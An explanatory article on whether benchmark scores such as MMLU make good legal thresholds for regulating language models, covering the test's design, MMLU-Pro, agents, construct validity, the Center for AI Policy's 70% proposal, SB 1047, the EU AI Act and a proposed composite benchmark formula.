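# Whether benchmark scores such as MMLU are good targets for policy on language models

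## What does MMLU measure, and what is it to make a score a policy target?

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a 2020 exam for language models, with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. MMLU is a knowledge benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and for some years almost every developer quoted its model's MMLU score at release.

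Governments have begun to use benchmark scores to identify which models need their attention. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that benchmarks will help to decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. Some laws and proposals also attach duties to a model's score on a general test. The usual objection is that such a test measures what a model knows, while the harms lawmakers fear most would come from models that act, using tools over many steps and changing things outside the conversation. The strength of this objection depends on what the score measures and what lawmakers use it for.

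### The test and its scoring

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to measure the knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses web pages, books and encyclopedias. Earlier tests had covered common sense and reading comprehension, and the best models had reached roughly human level on some of them within a year. The team therefore chose subjects that people have to study, including professional law, computer security, nutrition, moral scenarios and US foreign policy. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for admission. Each subject has at least 100 test questions. The score is based on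 14,079 questions, and testers use the rest as worked examples or to choose their settings.

A question in computer security might look like this one, which is made up but has the form of the real ones:

> A company stores its users' passwords as hashes, without adding a random "salt" to each. What does the missing salt make easier for someone who steals the file?
>
> (A) Reading every password directly, without guessing
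> (B) Checking one precomputed table of guesses against all users at once
> (C) Logging in with no password at all
> (D) Changing the hash function that the server uses

The answer is B. In the 2020 procedure, the model receives a line that names the subject, up to five solved questions from that subject, then the new question and the word "Answer:". The testers compare the probabilities the model gives each of the four letters as the next piece of text, and count the most probable letter as its answer. The model cannot look anything up, or try something and see whether it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the format largely for convenience, because free text is hard to mark.

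Later testers have often scored MMLU differently. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had each model write out the letter of its answer, since many companies' interfaces do not reveal the probabilities. Their results differed from the developers' own by up to 5 percentage points; GPT-4 fell from 86.4% to 82.4%. In Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, the version in a test library from the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.1 scored 84% on a sample of questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% before the run timed out, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, because it explained its working on each problem and the scoring program accepts only a bare answer.

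In the original paper, the three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the largest reached 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question-and-answer sets, got 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, but this figure needs some caution because they did not have experts sit the test. They used the 95th-percentile candidate's score on the underlying exams (about 87% for the medical one) and made an educated guess where they had no such score.

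GPT-3's average score in 2020 hid large differences between subjects. It answered 69% of the questions on US foreign policy correctly but only 26% of those on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine than on elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it acquired facts more readily than procedures. They gave one example in which GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

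### MMLU-Pro

By 2024, MMLU no longer separated the best models. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, and most of the leading models of early and mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small models on the old questions and discarded the 5,886 that more than four models got right. They added problems from a science and engineering website and from two sets of university-level problems, and merged the 57 subjects into 14 fields. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote more wrong options, for up to ten choices per question, so random guessing gets about one in ten right. Human experts checked the answers and removed faulty questions, leaving 12,032.

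GPT-4o, the best model tested, fell from 87.4% on MMLU to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo widened from one percentage point to nine. Reasoning in writing before answering raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19%, whereas most models do better on MMLU when they answer straight away. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge of the field. MMLU-Pro therefore tests reasoning more than MMLU does, but it is still a multiple-choice exam with one correct answer per question.

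### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes this phrase from Willison as the common short definition. For example, the owner of a web shop might ask an agent to fix the weakness in the exam question above, passwords stored without a salt.

The software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, combines the request and a list of tools (search the files, edit a file, run a program) into one text and passes it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a few words in a fixed format that name a tool and what to do with it. Here, the call is to search the shop's code for the place that stores passwords. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text. Given this longer text, the model produces its next call, an edit that adds a salt to every hash. The next call runs the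 shop's tests, and one fails because the old hashes have no salt, so existing customers can no longer log in. The scaffold adds that result to the text too. The model's second edit keeps the old hashes valid until each customer next logs in, when the shop replaces them. The tests pass, and the model writes an ordinary message with no tool call, which the scaffold treats as the end of the task. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle for both robots and coding agents.

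The important step is the failed test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes an agent from a single model call by this kind of feedback, in which the agent takes in the results of its actions and revises what it does next. A fixed script that never changes course is not an agent either. In practice the line is blurry, and *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. On its reading of the existing definitions, a system is more agentic the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model itself decides what happens next.

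The exam question and the repair job require the same fact about salts. But the exam question takes one call to the model and has one right letter, whereas many different edits would repair the shop, and a bad one would lock out its customers. Agents also cost more to test. Kapoor and colleagues mention a coding agent whose makers capped each attempt at $4, which buys hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. An MMLU score describes the model alone, but an agent's result depends as much on the scaffold, so the same model can do well with one set of tools and badly with another.

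### Four jobs for a score

Making a score a policy target means letting an official decision depend on it. There are four such decisions, here called coverage, safeguards, ranking and tracking. A score that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Coverage means deciding which models or developers a law applies to. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the measure for this an initial filter. They want it to be cheap, hard to evade and available before a model is in use, and they accept that it will be crude because a closer look comes afterwards. They therefore prefer training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to any test of what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses capability benchmarks instead. Its definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad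 set of these benchmarks. It argues that capabilities are what matter and that inputs such as compute are only proxies for them, but grants that cruder measures are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

The safeguards decision is when to require a licence, a security measure or a delay. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the capability thresholds that some AI companies have adopted for this purpose, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which extra safety measures become necessary. A number that settles this decision has to track a particular danger at a particular level, because no second test follows to correct it. Heim and Koessler argue against basing the decision on compute alone, and their reason applies to any general measure that is only loosely related to the danger.

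Ranking models by score is meant to help an inspectorate choose which to examine when, for example, it has staff for three and twenty are on the market. Only the order of the scores matters for this purpose, but it has to be right among the strongest models, whose MMLU scores had bunched together by 2024.

Tracking means following the whole field over the years, to inform a budget or warn of rapid change. No company's licence depends on the result, so an error in a single score does little harm. But the test has to stay the same, and it has to be hard enough that the best models can still score higher. MMLU worked well for a time. The best GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, a rise that reflected the field's rapid progress. After that, scores hardly rose, though the models kept improving.

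### When a score stands in for a danger

Suppose a law requires a licence for every model that scores above 85% on MMLU, because legislators worry that a model running as an agent could break into a company's network. That risk is hard to measure, so they use the model's score on exam questions about subjects such as nutrition as a proxy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that regulators who use a benchmark this way assume that the score carries information about the quality it stands in for.

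Whether it does is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to show that a questionnaire captures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by separating the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the result. In the licensing law, the phenomenon is the ability to break into networks, the task is answering exam questions, the metric is the share of correct letters, and the claim is that models above 85% are dangerous enough to need a licence. The connection between the phenomenon and the task is the weak one. Even if MMLU were an excellent measure of academic knowledge, the law would still have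 a validity problem, because validity depends on how a test is used and not on the test alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) makes the same point about mathematics, arguing that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular benchmark. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

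If the score is a weak proxy for danger, the law will require licences for some harmless models (false positives), such as a homework tutor that scores 87% and has no tools, and miss some dangerous ones (false negatives). *Frontier AI Auditing* points to systems trained on specialised data as a likely source of false negatives, because they may have dangerous abilities in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks.

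Moving the line trades one kind of mistake for the other. Take twenty imaginary models, four of which could carry out the break-in:

| Licence required above | Models above the line | Dangerous models among them | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 85% | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 88% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No line in the table eliminates both false positives and false negatives, and only a measure closer to the danger itself could. The best line depends on what it is used for. For coverage, which may require no more than notifying a regulator, ten false positives are acceptable if there are no false negatives. If the same line decides who must hold a licence, ten developers of harmless models have to wait for permission to release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions, which would correct some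 false positives. False negatives are harder to correct because regulators never review models below the line.

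## Who has tried to write benchmark scores into law?

The most direct attempt came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that launched in Washington in 2023. It wanted Congress to set up a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license the development of "frontier AI". Developers would also be strictly liable for severe harm, meaning liable even if they had taken care. Under the proposal, a model would count as frontier AI if it crossed any one of several thresholds, one of which was 70% on MMLU. Judging from the debate that followed, the others concerned the amount of training text, the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and the cost of training.

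The debate took place on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in the dangers of AI, where the Center had announced its launch. Thomas Larsen, the Center's executive director and a former AI safety researcher, answered the critics there and explained how he had chosen the number.

### Why the line stood at 70%

A commenter called 1a3orn asked why 70% should separate the models that need a licence from those that don't. Larsen replied that a law needs a concrete definition of frontier AI, and that he didn't claim the thresholds marked exactly which models could cause a catastrophe. He thought probably no existing model could. He wanted the authority to have legal power over every model that might be dangerous. Nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before training, so a definition that broad would also cover some harmless models.

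The number came from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. It was the best open model of the time and scored 68.9%. Larsen saw little point in regulating weaker models, because anyone refused a licence for one could use Llama 2 instead. He found it plausible that someone could build stronger models up into something dangerous, so the Center set its threshold just above Llama 2's score. He also thought that if governments ever tried to halt AI progress worldwide, developers might carry on by improving the best open model, and he wanted the government to be able to stop them.

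The 70% threshold therefore had nothing to do with the content of the exam, and any general test on which Llama 2 had a known score would have served equally well. By the same reasoning, once somebody released an open model that scored 75%, licensing models between 70% and 75% would be as pointless as licensing those below Llama 2. Larsen accepted this and expected that the Center might raise the threshold before any law passed. A rule covering "models better than the best open one" would have followed his reasoning more closely than a fixed percentage, though someone would have to decide which model is best, and on which test.

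Llama 2 was also only 1.1 percentage points below the threshold, and a different way of scoring MMLU can move a model's result by more than that. A law of this kind would have to specify the testing procedure as well as the threshold, or a model like Llama 2 could need a licence when one tester scores it but not when another does.

### Too many harmless models

Several people in the Center for AI Policy's launch thread thought the 70% threshold was far too low. One pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, already scored about that much and was nowhere near causing a catastrophe. Another commenter, Bleys, reported dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 above 70%. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to some purpose with extra training, and is cheap enough for hobbyists to do. Bleys called these models "laughably far from threats" and predicted that MMLU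 would soon be outmoded as a criterion. Bleys would not be surprised if Llama models passed 80% within six months, and GPT-4 had already reached 89% with careful prompting and allowance for errors in the test.

Larsen answered that the threshold marked which models the government could reject, and that he had deliberately set it well below the level at which a model could cause catastrophe. This is a fair reply to the complaint that a model scoring 70% is harmless, since he had never said otherwise. It is a weaker reply to 1a3orn's next point, that an authority with so low a threshold would receive thousands of applications. The authority might study each one and become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish, because almost nothing it examined had any bearing on catastrophe, or it might approve them all without looking. 1a3orn thought it could even do both at once, and gave the US drug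 regulator as an example.

Another commenter in the Center for AI Policy's thread searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 3,276 results. The proposal would have covered these models mainly because of its training-data threshold of one trillion tokens. Llama 2 had trained on more than that, so its descendants were covered whatever they scored. The MMLU threshold would also have required a licence for fine-tuned versions that scored above 70%. Critics doubted that any authority could find the people making these versions. One added that large companies would pay the fines, while small developers would stop work and wait for permission.

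One commenter took the danger more seriously but still thought the Center was understating the reach of its proposal, and expected it to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year. If the amount needed halves every year, it falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, in ten years, and a developer can then do with 10²⁴ operations what once took 10²⁷. A threshold low enough to stay safe for long will therefore cover a great many developers. The same holds for a fixed exam score, which also takes less computation to reach each year.

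The Center had said its plan would leave the vast majority of AI developers alone. In response to the thread, it revised a sentence to say that the plan would regulate "only a few technical labs" and the people working with their models. A critic replied that the people working with these models were a very large community, since the most popular version of Llama 2 alone had over 500,000 downloads.

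### Planning as the better target

A higher number would have resolved many of these complaints. Bleys also objected that existing language models could not plan or pursue objectives, which would apply to any number. The models could act only within a narrow range, after engineers had deliberately connected them to other software, and Bleys expected the resulting harm to be limited and mostly economic. Existing criminal law would probably cover anyone who used such a system to do harm on purpose.

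Bleys wanted future regulation to test for two abilities instead. One was forming a more general representation of the world than a model gets from predicting the next word. The other was goal-directed planning by a system that weighs costs and rewards against what it perceives, works out complex actions and keeps what it learns from them.

This is an early version of the objection that MMLU measures knowledge while the danger comes from agents. But it also depends on the claim that the language models of 2023 had "no ability to be made objective-driven and autonomous in any real sense". According to Bleys, a model that could act on its own would need a new design from the outset, and its arrival would be an obvious turning point.

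One of the two claims can be true even if the other is false. If language models can't be made autonomous, an MMLU threshold is a waste of time, because it covers only models that can't do much harm. If they can, an ordinary chatbot model becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a good enough scaffold for it, and the regulator badly needs to know which models would make capable agents. MMLU wasn't built to measure that, though its scores might still be a rough guide. The claim about autonomy is a prediction about engineering, and it can be tested against how agents have performed since 2023.

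1a3orn had a different worry about agents, which also appears in the Center for AI Policy's thread. Language models may be among the safest materials for building agents. If the law held them back, other agents, trained by trial and error, might arrive in a few years without thousands of useful assistants in place to help with computer security and watch for signs of malice. Someone replied that the proposal would cover those other agents too. That may be true of the cost and size thresholds, but the MMLU threshold could miss an agent trained by trial and error to operate computer networks, because it need not be good at questions about nutrition or professional law.

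### The Center's replies and the rival triggers

Larsen made several concessions. The Center would drop the training-data line, exempt open models that were already out, and give a fast-track exemption to models that met the definition but clearly posed no danger. It also planned to move to tiers, so that developers of lower-tier models would have to report to the authority but wouldn't need a licence. He stressed that the definition described the models the authority had power over, and that the authority would restrict far fewer.

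The tiers are the most important of these changes, because the original proposal used one number for both coverage and safeguards. With a reporting tier, a low threshold could bring a model to the authority's attention without also requiring its developer to ask for permission.

The exemption is less satisfactory, because it is unclear whether it covers fine-tuned models. If a hobbyist takes Llama 2, which is exempt at 68.9%, and trains it up to 71%, the result is a new model above the threshold. Larsen wanted to prevent anyone from improving open models further, which suggests that the hobbyist should need a licence, but the critics most wanted to protect this kind of developer. A fast track would help only if it were fast enough for someone who makes a new version every week.

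The critics also proposed triggers of their own:

| Trigger | Proposed by | How the line would change over time |
|---|---|---|
| A training cost above $10 million | Bleys | It could fall each year under a rule in the law |
| A budget above $100 million for AI computing | Bleys | No rule given |
| A set percentage of the best model's performance | Bleys | An agency would reset the measures and percentages yearly, or sooner in an emergency |
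| A specific, clearly measurable capability | Bleys | An agency could add capabilities to the list |
| Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods | Another commenter | The adjustment would grow as methods improve |
| A number of operations or dollars | Another commenter | It would fall steadily, for example by half each year |

The budget threshold is the simplest. It applies to organisations, so nobody has to test a model, and Bleys noted that it would cover all the big laboratories (OpenAI had spent over $400 million on computing in 2022). The commenter who suggested effective compute objected to a cost threshold because costs fall every year as hardware and methods improve. Two of the proposals lower the threshold each year, which would meet that objection if legislators guessed the rate correctly.

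Of these proposals, only Bleys's, which sets the threshold at a percentage of the best performance, uses general test scores without a fixed number. It would cover only models near the frontier, as intended. But the law would stop covering a model once enough better ones appeared, even though the model was as capable as before. That is a serious defect if danger begins at some absolute level of ability, but it matters less if the purpose is to watch the newest and least understood models.

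### The model bill of 2024

In October 2023, Larsen (2023) repeated the Center for AI Policy's call for licensing frontier models to a federal advisory committee. Companies would get a licence if their safety and security plans were adequate for the risks, but he did not propose a benchmark threshold. In April 2024, the Center's *Release* (2024) offered Congress a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which again included benchmarks. The blogger Zvi goes through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*.

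The bill sorts models into four tiers. A model is of low concern if its final training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, and its developer has no duties. At 10²⁴ operations or more, it is of medium concern unless it qualifies for a higher tier. The developer of a medium-concern model must register a training plan in advance, including the model's purpose and the most compute the run will use, and then test the model every month. If the model reaches 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, it becomes a high-concern model, and the developer must stop training and report to the new agency. High-concern models need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and its release to users. Very high-concern models face even stricter measures.

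In this design, compute determines which models are covered, and benchmarks determine when a covered model moves up a tier. This solves a practical problem with the 2023 proposal. With an MMLU threshold, developers could not have known before training whether they needed a licence, because a model must exist before it can be tested. They can calculate how many operations they will use before they start, and monthly tests detect a change of tier during training. The bill still has part of the problem, since the registration before training is also supposed to include the model's final benchmark scores, a requirement that Zvi found odd.

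Under the bill, a developer whose model reaches 80% on any benchmark on the list has to halt a training run that may have cost millions of dollars and apply for permits that the agency can refuse. GPT-4 had passed 80% on MMLU a year before the bill appeared, while on a new and difficult test that score could be years away. Because a single result is enough, the easiest benchmark on the list sets the real threshold. An 80% score on an easy test is not evidence that a model fits the bill's own description of high concern, which is having at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier.

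The bill requires the head of the agency to review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and fix any that are inadequate. Zvi wanted the agency to also have a duty to relax thresholds that no longer made sense. This matters a good deal for benchmark thresholds because new models tend to score higher. A fixed threshold of 80% covers more models every year, so it will most often need to be raised.

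The fast track remained as a form of less than two pages for systems such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generators. Zvi objected that the list classifies systems by purpose, when the model's underlying abilities matter more. A developer could fine-tune a powerful general model to recommend films, and the model might keep all its earlier abilities. Zvi also thought that 10²⁴ operations was too low a starting point, and that companies determined to evade a purely technical rule would succeed.

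A year later the Center for AI Policy published another bill. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) describes permits based on independent private audits. According to the Center's announcement, the bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, a hundred times the figure Bleys had suggested in 2023. It also exempts narrow AI with limited uses. Within two years, the Center had gone from proposing a licence at 70% on MMLU to setting a threshold based on training spending.

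### California's SB 1047

California came closer to passing a law. The state Senate passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in May 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, raising concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

Early drafts of SB 1047 appear to have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models that could be expected to perform as well as one of those on commonly used benchmarks. The later text seems to have replaced the benchmark comparison with a condition about the cost of training.

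The advantage of such a comparison is that the threshold stays at the same level of performance as methods improve. A fixed compute threshold would let through increasingly capable models as developers need less computation for the same result. But a performance comparison is difficult to apply, because someone has to know how a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would score, and two models trained with the same compute can score quite differently. The phrase "commonly used benchmarks" also leaves open which tests count and what happens when their results conflict. A developer deciding whether the law applies would find it much easier to check how much computing time it had used.

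After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, its recommendations led to SB 53, a much narrower bill that focuses on transparency and applies to developers who use an extraordinary amount of compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations and says the state will report each year from 2027 on whether it needs updating. The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same number, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Third Way, a Washington think tank, says laws most often define frontier models by compute.

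### The EU AI Act

The European Union has given benchmarks a place in law. The EU AI Act's *Article 51*, which took effect on 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It singles out those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from especially high capabilities and could spread widely, with effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act also applies to US companies that want to operate in the EU market.

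A model can qualify as having systemic risk in two ways. Under paragraph 1(a), it qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. For the first route, paragraph 2 adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

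Suppose a model took only 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train but performs as well as the best on the market. The presumption doesn't apply, because the model is below 10²⁵, but it may still meet the condition in paragraph 1(a), for which compute is only one kind of evidence. Article 51 doesn't specify a test or a score, so the developer might believe that the model doesn't qualify while the Commission believes that it does. The Commission can settle the matter by designating the model under paragraph 1(b). A developer who disagrees can give reasons and ask the Commission to reassess the designation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the power to designate smaller models as a difference from US bills, which mostly rely on high thresholds for compute, cost or revenue.

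Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the introductory text that explains the law's purpose and guides its interpretation, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models have been shown to do. The standard is therefore relative to the frontier, much like the percentage Bleys had proposed. A fixed score, such as 70% on MMLU, could not express it for long because the score would have to rise with every better model.

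The recital also outlines the criteria the Commission should weigh when it designates a model, including the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it has access to. Benchmark results enter this assessment through point (e) of Annex XIII, so the Commission can consider them alongside the facts that matter most about an agent, namely how independently it works and what it can do with its tools. Critics of the 70% line had wanted factors of this sort to count under the law. Such factors are easier to consider in a decision about one model than in an automatic trigger, because officials can weigh several kinds of evidence and explain how they did it.

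Recital 111 sets a demanding standard for automatic triggers, saying that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. MMLU covers enough subjects that it may predict generality, but it has weak construct validity as a predictor of risk, as already described. The recital also notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, or once the businesses that deploy it start to work with it. This is a further reason to doubt such benchmarks as triggers, because a test of the bare model is run before most of that experience is available.

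The Commission can put benchmarks into the rules by delegated act, a kind of EU rule that amends or adds to the less essential parts of a law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to the Commission.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) describes an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission's top priority was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. Its priorities also included a review of the compute threshold. It had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, though it was uncertain whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

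It is understandable for the Commission to work on the compute threshold first, because that threshold already decides which models the law presumes to be risky, and an outdated number has immediate effects. For a benchmark threshold, the Commission would have to start from scratch and defend the result as a strong predictor of risk. Its Joint Research Centre has proposed a formula for computing one, but the formula is not binding. Without a delegated act that names the tests and sets a level, developers of models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations have no benchmark score to check their models against.

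## How would a legal threshold be computed from benchmark scores?

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compares it with a reference model's. Under the proposal, a model that does at least as well as the reference model would have "high-impact capabilities" in the sense of the EU AI Act. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the proposal in October 2025. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren were among 15 outside experts who advised the Centre on the Act, and the proposal is their own opinion, not the Commission's.

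Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. Four are sets of questions or short exercises: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond (198 science questions, some of which take a human expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics set) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The other two test agents. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent repairs faults in real software, and in MLE-Bench it does machine-learning engineering. They think the basket needs at least one agent benchmark and preferably several, but the formula in their worked example includes neither of these two.

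The proposal also sets conditions for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be well known, with more than 100 citations, for example, and it should measure general abilities or an ability that the other benchmarks miss. It should be public, so that developers can test their own models. As a rule of thumb, running it should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. Agent benchmarks have the most trouble meeting the cost limit, so the proposal cuts SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks to 50.

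### From four scores to one number

Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. If each model is a dot on a chart of MMLU-Pro scores against GPQA-diamond scores, the dots form a long, thin cloud that rises from bottom left to top right. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line along which the dots are most spread out, called the first principal component. A model's position along this line is a single number that keeps as much of the difference between models as one line can. With four tests the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret a model's position on the line as its general capability.

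They proceed as follows:

1. Collect the scores. Their table has 33 models, released between 2023 and early 2025, each with a score on the four tests.
2. Standardise them. From each score, subtract the average for that test, then divide by the spread (the standard deviation). The average on GPQA-diamond is 39% and the spread roughly 15 points, so GPT-4o's 43.9% becomes about 0.3. Without this step, the test with the most widely spread scores would dominate.
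3. Find the first component. This gives one number per test, which determines how much its standardised score counts.
4. Choose a reference model and use its result as the threshold. They take GPT-4o.

Once the averages and spreads are fixed, the second and third steps reduce to a formula that anyone can apply to the raw scores, written as fractions of 1:

> Score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

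P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

The last term makes the result zero for a model with average scores. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because its scores vary less, so a difference of one percentage point means more. After standardisation the four tests count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%.

Here is the calculation for GPT-4o and for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral that comes next in the ranking:

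| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score | Mistral Large's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

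With unrounded weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues get 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Mistral Large. The threshold is therefore 0.99, and Mistral Large falls 0.05 below it.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between the models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The score uses only the first, so it leaves out almost a third of the variation. It is least accurate for a model with an unusual profile, such as one that is far better at mathematics than at anything else.

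The proposal also includes a simpler version, which gives each of the four tests a weight of one quarter, for regulators who find the full method too hard to explain. In the example, GPT-4o then averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%, and the same nine models reach the threshold.

### How the line works on the 33 models

The nine models are OpenAI's o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. This looks like a reasonable list of the strongest models available in early 2025, apart from the obvious omission of DeepSeek-R1.

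A few questions can decide whether a model near the threshold crosses it. Each correct answer on GPQA-diamond adds 3.27 ÷ 198, or about 0.0165, to a model's score. Mistral Large got 83 questions right and GPT-4o got 87. Mistral Large would have needed four more right answers to cross the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend testing at a temperature of 1, at which a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model had an even chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly, its total would typically vary by about four. The same researchers recommend averaging three runs on this test, which would cut the variation to about two questions.

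The type of average also matters. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, examines which models count as general-purpose. It proposes testing four broad cognitive domains, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and compares several ways of combining the results without choosing one or setting a threshold. Besides the ordinary average, it considers the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a model more for a weak result in any one domain. Applied to the four scores in the table, either of these would put Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o, reversing their order at the threshold. Mistral Large's harmonic mean is 59.0% and GPT-4o's is 58.4%, because GPT-4o's high HumanEval score no longer makes up for its weaker mathematics. Which average to use depends on what "high-impact" is supposed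 to mean. If a model has to be good at everything, an ordinary average gives too much credit to models that excel in only some areas.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best models in the world when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. It ranks 31st out of 33, with 7% on GPQA-diamond, because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. The testing software wasn't set up for models that reason at length, which is also why Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on MMLU in the UK test library. Hobbhahn and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's result to the testing and warn that the table may contain more cases like it. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, is probably one, since it scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other tests.

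There are errors in the other direction too. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on MATH-level-5, the third-best result in the table, which can't be right. Both Llama 2 models also have 39.3% on GPQA-diamond, exactly the average of the other 31, so these are presumably among the missing entries that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated. Such errors also affect other models' results, because the averages, spreads and weights are all computed from the whole table. A regulator would need clean data for every model in it, including those far from the threshold.

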